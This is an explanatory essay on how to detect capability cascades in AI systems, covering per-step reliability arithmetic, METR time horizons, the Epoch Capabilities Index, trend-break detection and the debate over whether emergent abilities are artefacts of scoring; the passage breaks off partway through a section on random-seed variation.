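# Detecting cascades in AI capabilities: how to tell when a small gain will unlock many others

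## What a capability cascade is and what detecting one involves

A capability is something an AI system can do to a stated standard, such as translating a letter or finding a bug in a program. In a capability cascade, one gain in capability makes others reachable, and these make further ones reachable in turn. The first gain may be small. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then write, reason and operate other software.

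Cascades matter for planning around AI because most forecasts extend past trends, and a trend from before a cascade is a poor guide to the pace of progress once it starts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, recommends monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends.

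### How a cascade can arise

One way a small gain can unlock many tasks is by improving reliability. Many useful tasks take a long series of steps, and a single uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. Software that books flights, for example, has to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and airline reviews, then apply discounts and choose. If a booking takes 20 steps and the software gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete about 36% of bookings without an error. At 99%, it will complete about 82%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the software never corrects one, though real systems sometimes do. The flight example comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), who point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests made of short questions can give the impression that progress is slowing while the length of feasible tasks is growing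 rapidly. A gain like this unlocks many tasks at once rather than one after another. It starts a chain if one of the newly feasible tasks, such as checking and correcting long pieces of work, raises reliability again.

A cascade can also start with a prerequisite, a capability without which another cannot be learned or performed, or only with much more difficulty. A child who learns to read can then use a history book, a recipe and a bus timetable without being taught each one separately. Cremer and Whittlestone (2024), in *Artificial Canaries*, a chapter first published in 2021, propose looking for such capabilities in AI. They cite the idea that a musical protolanguage made grammar possible in early humans, and they suggest that stochastic gradient descent, a training technique, arguably prepared the way for unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition.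 The word "prerequisite" can be too strong for the evidence, though. When Cremer and Whittlestone draw an arrow from one milestone to another, they mean at minimum that progress on the first allows further progress on the second, which does not establish that the first is necessary.

Sometimes an AI can't do a task until several skills are all good enough. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a jump in practical ability once the last missing piece is in place. That piece may be only a modest improvement, and an observer who tracked only the skills that were already strong would miss it.

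The remaining route is through research, where an AI system helps to develop its own successor. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the full loop, in which AI systems do research that yields more capable systems, and those do better research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI. A weak effect at any stage can weaken the whole loop. For example, extra labour may not help much if experiments need scarce computing power.

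Even if AI makes research faster, this loop may not produce self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up while all outside inputs, such as staff and computing power, stay fixed. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even if no self-sustaining acceleration follows. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that each new improvement takes more work to find than the one before. AI's contribution would therefore have to keep growing just to maintain the faster rate of progress.

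### The quantities that analysts track

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, usually giving a result between 0 and 100 per cent. The research group Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the leading models all score near the top, so the test no longer separates them.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most of the training has traditionally been pre-training, in which the model goes through huge amounts of text, predicting each next fragment. Loss measures the error in those predictions, and training reduces it. Loss falls in a regular way as compute increases, which makes it attractive to forecasters. But Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that loss does not directly describe performance on any real-world task. For example, we can't tell from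 a model's loss whether it can book a flight.

After pre-training, developers train the model further to shape it for particular uses. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics and describes it as harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A capability can therefore appear during this later training with no matching change in pre-training loss, and a forecaster who tracks only pre-training loss and compute would have no warning of it.

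A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. When several models are tested on the same two benchmarks, their results show which benchmark is harder, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on harder ones. One number can summarize many benchmarks because models that do well on one tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150.

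A time horizon measures AI capability in human working time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI agents (models given tools and left to work through many steps) then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which a curve fitted to the results predicts success half the time. This is not how long an agent can work alone, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on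 the rest.

In May 2026, METR warned that its task set could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

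### Patterns that resemble a cascade

Fast growth alone is not a cascade. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the task length that leading models can handle, or roughly tenfold growth a year. But if each doubling takes as long as the one before, the pace is steady and a forecaster can extrapolate the trend. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, estimated capability also rises steadily, in a straight line over time, even though the method uses no information about dates or compute. Such a line could still hide cascades, because an average over dozens of benchmarks could stay smooth while one narrow skill unlocks a whole family of others. Aggregate measures are therefore better for detecting large cascades than local ones.

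A real jump may also unlock no further capabilities. A model may improve sharply at something no other capability depends on, or the next capability may require something else the model still lacks. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software work, partly because the models perceived screens poorly. Better programming alone would not have closed that gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard the group expects of an employee. To call a jump the start of a cascade, an analyst needs evidence that it made at least one further capability reachable.

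Other jumps exist only in the measurement. If the pass mark is 50, a pupil whose mark rises from 49 to 51 goes from fail to pass, though she has learned very little. Benchmark scores can jump in the same way. Epoch AI plots the expected score on each benchmark against the ECI, and where the curve is steep, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. Researchers disagree about how many reported "emergent abilities", which larger models have and smaller ones lack, are jumps of this kind.

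The choice of scale can also hide a change or make the same progress look different. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the output every few hours and measures the share of correct work, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. The other measures the longest task the AI can finish within a tolerable error rate, which has no ceiling. The first must eventually see progress flatten out, while the second may see continual gains from the same models. Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability* and argues that, unlike the Celsius scale, no existing scale of AI capability has units of constant size. If he is right, "the pace doubled" is always a claim about a particular measure. That seems a good reason to check that several measures agree before believing in a change.

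### Foreseeing, noticing and explaining

Detection covers three problems. One is foreseeing a threshold, which means predicting the level of some input or skill around which a small change will have an unusually large effect. The evidence is indirect and comes from results from smaller models, partial successes on hard tasks, and knowledge of which skills depend on which. Foreseeing a threshold gives the longest warnings, but also the least certain ones. Epoch AI argued in a newsletter that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do with some minimal competence, but a much worse one for tasks it cannot do at all. A cascade consists largely of tasks that AI could not do at all beforehand.

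Detecting a change of pace while it is under way requires a dated record of progress. The analyst looks for a trend break, a date after which the measure grows at a different rate. Finding the break requires some results from after it, so detection always comes after the first gain in a cascade, though perhaps before later ones. The acceleration test in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes a single break date, but Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration might build up more continuously.

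The last step is to establish the cause. Progress can speed up because companies bought more computing power, hired more people or found a better training method, and only some of these explanations involve a cascade. Telling them apart requires records of staff, compute and working practices that usually only the developer holds. The main example so far is METR's study of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR ruled out faster growth in compute and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Finding the cause gives no warning of the change it explains, but it helps predict what comes next, because progress continues very differently after a one-off improvement in training method than it does in a research loop.

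### False alarms, missed alarms and lead time

A false alarm is a report of a change that did not occur, and noisy measurements can easily cause one. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Anyone who treated the central estimate as exact could well have seen a leap or a stall that was due more to the choice of tasks than to the model.

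The false alarm rate is the share of cases with no real change that a method flags anyway. A low rate can mislead when real changes are rare. Suppose an analyst checks 100 skills, two of which are accelerating, using a method with a 5 per cent false alarm rate. The analyst should expect about five false alarms and at most two true ones, so most of the alarms will be wrong.

A missed alarm is a real change that the method fails to report. Short records are a common cause. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures and found it on three, mostly in programming and mathematics. On the fourth, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, so a test had little chance of finding a break. "No acceleration detected" can therefore mean either that there was none or that the test missed it, and the length of the record helps to tell which. Companies' internal warning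 systems can also miss changes. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Making a method more sensitive reduces missed alarms but also produces more false ones, and the right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does.

Lead time, the interval between a warning and the event it warns of, has to exceed the time people need to respond. Cremer and Whittlestone would focus on applications that are near enough for people to influence today but whose effects have not yet appeared. Measurement uses up some of the lead time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run a time-horizon evaluation, and its study at Anthropic took eleven weeks, which is most of the time one doubling takes at the pace Faisal reports.

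### The order of the work

The analyst starts with the reliability calculation because it needs only a step accuracy and a list of tasks to show where a small gain would make many of those tasks achievable. Next, the analyst chooses a measure and checks that it neither creates jumps nor hides them, since any flaw in the measure will affect every later result. Before mapping dependencies, the analyst tests whether one skill really has to precede another, because otherwise the map will be little more than opinion. The analyst then uses the map to decide which thresholds are worth forecasting.

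After obtaining those forecasts, the analyst tests the record of progress for a trend break, and can also try the indicators that ecologists and climate scientists use to look for signs of an approaching tipping point. If the pace has changed, the analyst estimates how much of the change comes from AI's contribution to research and whether that contribution can sustain itself. The analyst then uses all of these results to choose indicators and alarm levels, and should write the levels down before the next models arrive because they are too easy to change afterwards.

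## Working out which tasks a small gain in reliability unlocks

The flight-booking figures in the previous section came from a formula. If a task has n steps, the software gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the result, then the chance of success is pⁿ. For the 20-step booking at 95% accuracy, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

To find out which tasks are within reach, the analyst turns the formula round. The analyst picks a success rate s that is good enough, sets pⁿ equal to s and takes logarithms of both sides. The longest task that meets the standard has this many steps:

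n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If s is 0.5 and p is 0.90, that is −0.693 divided by −0.105, or about 6.6, so the chance of success drops below half at the seventh step. The table gives the results for other accuracies and stricter standards, rounded to whole steps.

| Accuracy on each step | Longest task at 50% success | At 80% success | At 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 10 |
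| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 21 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 105 |

When p is close to 1, −ln(p) is almost the same as 1 − p, so the 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate doubles the length. The same improvement in accuracy therefore adds far more steps when a system is already accurate. Raising accuracy by half a percentage point adds about a third of a step at 90% accuracy and 69 steps at 99%.

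Accuracy and length therefore also give very different impressions of the same progress. Suppose a developer halves the per-step error rate three times, from 1% to 0.5%, 0.25% and 0.125%. Accuracy rises by half a percentage point, then a quarter, then an eighth, so progress seems to be levelling off. Meanwhile, the 50% length doubles each time, from 69 steps to 138, 277 and 554. The two engineers in the previous section disagreed for this reason. Fogelson and colleagues found a similar contrast when they compared a developer whose spending on training compute keeps growing exponentially with one on a fixed budget, which benefits only from better hardware and algorithms. The gap between their time horizons widens indefinitely, but on tasks of a fixed length, such as four minutes or an hour, the gap in success rates first grows and then shrinks towards zero. Both results come from the same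 stylised trend, so neither measure is more correct than the other. Which one to use depends on whether the user needs longer tasks or fewer mistakes on the current ones.

An error rate that halves at regular intervals produces only steady doubling, which is not a cascade. A gain that looks small may also require much more compute. On the standard scaling estimates that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

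### From the formula to a list of tasks

Imagine an office with 40 routine jobs. Five take fewer than 69 steps, 25 take between 70 and 138, and ten take more than 300. If the office accepts a 50% success rate, software that improves from 99% to 99.5% reliability per step can do 30 of the jobs instead of five. Halving the error rate again raises the maximum length to 277 steps but adds no jobs. The number of tasks a gain unlocks depends on how many lie between the old maximum length and the new one. The formula doesn't give that number, so someone has to list the tasks and count their steps.

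The software's chance of completing a 100-step job rises from 37% to 61%. This is a big improvement, but the software could already complete such a job some of the time, and nothing special happens to it at the 50% line. Scoring that accepts only a perfect answer can make such gains look more sudden. An office that insisted on a 90% chance of success would still not hand over any of the 25 jobs.

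Most jobs also need several skills, and the software may be much better at some than at others. The success rate for the whole job is then the product of the success rates for each skill's share of the steps. Suppose a job has 20 steps of reading and 20 of calculation, each at 99.9% accuracy, and five steps of operating a website at 80%. The software would complete it 31% of the time. Making the reading and calculation flawless would raise this only to 33%, whereas improving the website steps to 98% would raise it to 87%. The same improvement would help every other job held back by those website steps, so fixing one weak skill can unlock many tasks at once.

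The skill that most limits a job is the one with the highest error rate multiplied by the number of times the job uses it, which isn't always the least accurate skill. If a job uses a 90% accurate skill once and a 99% accurate skill 200 times, errors in the first make 10% of attempts fail, while errors in the second make 87% fail.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) provides the closest experimental evidence for this weakest-link argument. Pushkin and Abbé gave language models the winning strategy for a puzzle in which two blocks of counters swap places, then asked for one move at a time. The models almost never erred on most moves, but on a few, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time in the larger puzzles. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers did not solve this, because a model tended to repeat the same wrong move. Pushkin and Abbé then made the model predict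 eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, so that a bad move could show up as a contradiction. On puzzles with 13 counters a side, which take 195 moves, o4-mini went from solving none to solving 76%. Looking ahead made it slightly less accurate on the easy moves, so the gain came from the hard ones. However, different models failed on largely different moves, so a repair that unlocks a task for one model may do little for another.

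### Running totals

The formula requires a step accuracy, but real tasks rarely divide into steps that are easy to count. Sinha and colleagues built a task that does. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the total. The model didn't have to devise a plan or remember facts, so any failure came from carrying out known steps incorrectly.

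The test used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer directly without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns, whereas a model that stayed 99% accurate on each turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, a difference that a test of single steps would have missed almost entirely. The models could look up words and add two numbers almost without fault when these skills were tested separately. But their accuracy declined when they had to keep track of a total, and declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

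Step accuracy was therefore not constant. It declined partly because the conversation grew longer and partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by rewriting the record of past turns. When they corrected every earlier answer, models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were almost perfect at turn 100. When they inserted wrong answers instead, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and it fell further as they inserted more. They call this effect self-conditioning, and increasing model size did not eliminate it. The reason may be that these models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

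Reasoning before answering fixed the problem, at least in the Qwen3 models trained to work that way. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the task right rather than to continue the text, or that earlier turns influenced them less because the set-up deleted their old reasoning. Telling ordinary models to reason step by step, or to check their previous totals, did not reliably fix the problem.

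Reasoning also let models do much more in a single reply. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six numbers at 80% accuracy. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the formula, these lengths imply a step accuracy of about 99.99% for GPT-5 and about 99.81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in step accuracy corresponds to an 18-fold difference in length.

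These were leading models in 2025, and adding numbers is very different from useful work. Sinha and colleagues treat success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also read failed runs from three more realistic tests of AI agents and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. They based that range on their reading of other researchers' notes, so it is only rough evidence that the problem occurs outside the laboratory task.

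### When errors cluster, spread or get corrected

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes the assumption that errors are independent as a useful null model rather than a confirmed law. The formula's estimates can be too high or too low, and it helps to know which.

This estimate is too pessimistic if the software can correct its own mistakes. If it catches and repairs a fraction r of them before they do any damage, the error rate that matters is (1 − p) × (1 − r). At 99% accuracy, catching half the mistakes extends the 50% length from 69 steps to 138, and catching nine in ten extends it to 693, even if first attempts at each step are no more accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which an agent can enter an error state and recover. In that model, survival over long runs depends mainly on how readily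 the agent detects its errors and recovers from them. The paper also cites a collection of 2,518 agent runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors. There seems to be a lot of room to improve r, so an analyst looking for a small gain that might start a cascade should probably measure it as well as p.

Clustering also makes the formula too pessimistic. Suppose half of all 100-step tasks have a step accuracy of 99.9% and the other half 98.1%. The average is 99%, so the formula gives a success rate of 37%. The true rate is 53%, because most failures fall on the harder half.

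*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of this kind in practice. Agents worked through chains of up to 20 connected jobs with simulated online services, such as renewing an expired login or repairing a rejected request. They also did each job on its own, so the researchers could multiply the separate success rates to predict how often a whole chain would succeed. For chains of 20, the prediction was 41.4%, but the 19 models achieved 74.4%, excluding two simulated settings in which no model passed a full-length chain. Some of the gap is due to the grading, which does not recheck every earlier job in a chain. The rest plausibly comes from clustering, since a model that copes with the early jobs in a setting tends to cope with the later ones. In 77% of the failed runs, the agent did all the work correctly and then gave a final answer that the grader rejected, and nearly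 all of those runs came from two settings. Fixing that last step might therefore unlock more than a general rise in accuracy would.

But longer tasks can also make their steps harder, and then the formula overestimates the chance of success. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave the small model Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic with either 24 or 48 steps, where the first 24 were identical. It got those 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, although these added only 144 tokens (short fragments of text). In a similar comparison of 48 and 96 steps, gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family, succeeded on the shared steps 31.5 percentage points less often in the longer task. Step accuracy measured on short tasks can thus be well above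 step accuracy in long ones.

Because the formula can err in both directions, it is better for choosing which tasks to test than for predicting the results. The analyst can use it to pick the tasks just beyond the length the model can now handle, and then run them in full.

### Using time instead of steps

METR's time horizons avoid counting steps by measuring tasks in human working time. Ord (2025) applied the same reasoning to them in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposing that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, with its 50% time horizon as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour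 task.

Under the model, the 80% time horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. His curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. The model would also explain why the 50% and 80% horizons had been doubling at the same pace, since a falling failure rate lengthens both in proportion. However, Ord judged the fit without a formal statistical comparison, and people did not follow the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate implies far less.

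Hamilton (2026) then fitted a curve that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. Its shape parameter, k, equals 1 when the rate is constant and is below 1 when the rate falls. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He put the typical k for AI agents at about 0.6.

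The change makes little difference near the 50% horizon but a large one far from it. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would succeed on 6% of 40-hour tasks if its failure rate were constant, and on 20% if the rate fell with k at 0.6. At 99% reliability the order reverses, and the agent could handle tasks of nearly nine minutes with the constant rate but only about 30 seconds with the falling one. According to Ord, METR's type of curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's but gives 99% horizons 20 times as long. An analyst can therefore say a fair amount about which tasks an agent will complete half the time, but very little about which it will complete almost always.

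Researchers also disagree about what a falling failure rate means. Agents may become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, but the fall could also come from combining tasks of different difficulty. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the hard ones produce most of the early failures and the easy ones make up most of the long successes. The combined failure rate then falls even if the rate within each task is constant. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper, and Zhao proved that curves of the kind METR and Hamilton fit are also consistent with a failure rate that rises within each task.

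Running the same task repeatedly shows whether failures belong to particular tasks or occur at random. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls as a task goes on. For several leading models, the estimates suggested that it rises. But this interpretation assumes that the opening of a long task is as easy as a short task, which was not true in the arithmetic experiment. Zhao recommends that evaluators build tasks of different lengths with the same opening steps and record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. This would take little extra work for benchmarks that already repeat their runs.

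## Choosing a measure that neither creates nor hides a jump

The pⁿ formula from the previous section also applies to tests that give credit only when every part of an answer is right. On such a test, steady improvement can look like a leap, and an analyst may report a cascade that didn't happen. An analyst can also make the opposite mistake, because a smooth average can hide real jumps in individual models. Researchers have argued about both problems since 2022, mostly in the debate over "emergent abilities".

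### The original claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They gathered published test results and plotted the scores against training compute. On the tests they highlighted, scores stayed close to random guessing until compute reached a certain level, then rose well above chance. Extending the earlier part of the curve would not have predicted the rise.

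One prominent example was arithmetic. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) quotes scores on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Another example was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including history, law and mathematics. Models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

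A run of failures can be misleading, as it was on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times as much compute, without the redesign that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

Wei and colleagues also counted techniques as emergent if they helped only larger models. For example, asking a model to write out its intermediate steps beat asking for a direct answer only above about 10²³ operations. Such techniques are perhaps the most interesting examples for detecting cascades, because a technique that starts to work can improve many tasks at once.

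Wei and colleagues raised the main objection to their finding in the paper itself, noting that scoring long answers by exact match could make many small gains look like a sudden jump. On six of the tasks, they found that smaller models were assigning more probability to the right answers even while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. They also thought that better training data might lower the thresholds.

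### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this doubt into a mathematical argument. Suppose that the loss on each token falls smoothly as models grow, for example as a power law:

L(N) = (N/c)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The probability of getting a token right is p = e^(−L), which also changes smoothly. If an answer has n tokens and errors are independent, the chance of an exact match is about pⁿ, while the expected number of wrong tokens is about n(1 − p). When n is large, the exact-match curve bends sharply and the wrong-token curve doesn't, even though both measures describe the same outputs.

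The table shows how seven hypothetical models would score on ten-token and fifty-token answers. Each model is three percentage points more accurate per token than the one before.

| Accuracy on each token | Wrong tokens in a ten-token answer | Exact match, ten tokens | Exact match, fifty tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 83% | 1.7 | 16% | 0.009% |
| 86% | 1.4 | 22% | 0.05% |
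| 89% | 1.1 | 31% | 0.3% |
| 92% | 0.8 | 43% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% | 7.7% |
| 98% | 0.2 | 82% | 36% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by 0.3 at every step. Exact match on ten tokens rises by about 5 points at the first step and 22 at the last, so improvement seems to accelerate when it is steady. The rise is still gradual enough that a careful observer would anticipate it. The fifty-token column looks much more like the published examples of emergence.

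Using too few questions or too few models can also make the curve look sharper. On a test with 100 fifty-token questions, each of the first four models would most likely score exactly zero and appear to lack the ability altogether. If only the first, third and seventh models existed, their ten-token scores would be 11%, 22% and 82%, which looks like a sudden breakthrough. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to only four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

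### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Scored by exact match, the models showed the familiar jump on longer answers. When they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that needed correcting, the improvement was smooth. They then generated more questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match.

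The second test in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. The researchers reasoned that if the jumps came from the models, they should appear under every reasonable metric. But at most five of the 39 metrics showed any, and in a list that another researcher had compiled by hand, two metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed cases. These were exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise. The 92% figure would be weaker evidence if most of the tasks used those two metrics anyway. BIG-Bench also has tens of thousands of combinations of task, metric and model family, so some jumps could appear by chance.

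The statistic Schaeffer and colleagues used to find jumps can miss one. It divides the range of a model family's scores by the square root of the median squared difference between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives the example of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 and the divisor is 10, so the statistic is 8.5. That is below the threshold Schaeffer and colleagues used, although most people would call the last step a jump. The survey also reports that changing the metric does not remove the discontinuity on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English.

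The third test created jumps where nobody had reported any. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, an "ability" to reconstruct images suddenly appeared. This shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that language models may have some genuine emergent abilities.

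*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) describes a similar case with longer reasoning. Its benchmark has questions about holidays, calendars and ages that take up to seven steps to solve. One requires working out someone's zodiac sign from forms of address and university history. Scores were close to zero for models with less training compute, then rose abruptly as compute increased. Son and colleagues fitted straight lines to the smaller models' accuracy at each step and used them to predict the results of the five best models. The predictions were accurate at every step except the last.

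The last step of the zodiac questions is a simple division, which is hardly new to a large model, so Son and colleagues suggest that errors had accumulated in earlier steps. This is plausible, but they did not test it by splitting the questions into smaller steps. If accumulated errors were the whole explanation, the curves might also start bending before the final step. Each of the two sets had only 50 questions, so a model that scored zero could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%.

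### Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

On some tests the jump remains even with a continuous metric, although Schaeffer and colleagues' argument implies that it should disappear. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. They plotted the scores against loss instead of size or compute. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size and however much text they were trained on.

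On eight of the datasets, scores improved steadily from the beginning. On two exams (MMLU and a Chinese one), a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and the Chinese translation of GSM8K, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. The same pattern appeared on the two exams when Du and colleagues measured the probability that a model assigned to the correct option, which can change by arbitrarily small amounts. They therefore proposed to call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Performance stays at chance while the loss L is above a threshold η, and improves as L falls below η.

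They also tried the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to smooth out jumps in Google's LaMDA models. It adds up the squared differences between the probability a model assigns to each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better. The score improved before the threshold, but this did not mean that the models were learning the material. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 25% scores 0.75, while a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random averages 1.5. The second model could therefore halve its score by spreading its confidence evenly, without getting any better at identifying the right answer. Because a smooth Brier curve can hide the point at which models start learning the material, analysts should mark the score for uninformed guessing on the graph.

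In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues likewise found that MMLU and CommonsenseQA still showed emergence under a continuous, probability-based metric. All-or-nothing scoring therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of the published jumps.

Part of what the models suddenly learned on MMLU may be how to take a multiple-choice test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 56 models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. With the standard format, which lists four options and asks the model to pick one, the jump remained even under the Brier score. With a "cloze" format, which shows the model only the question and measures which answer it rates as the most likely continuation, scores rose more smoothly, even though each answer was still scored as right or wrong.

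They also gave older models extra training on questions from other multiple-choice tests. Before this training, MMLU scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of training compute. After 64,000 examples, the scores began to rise at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, or 23 times less. A straight-line fit of scores against the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation, up from 63%. Extra training on mathematics problems also lowered the threshold on GSM8K. That test has no answer options, so the multiple-choice format cannot be the whole explanation.

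Scores on the original MMLU rose across its 57 subjects together, which an analyst could easily have mistaken for a cascade. If much of the rise came from models learning to answer by picking a letter, they had gained one skill needed in every subject, not a skill that unlocked many others. Testing the models in a second format would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Jumps that depend on luck

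Published curves usually show one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

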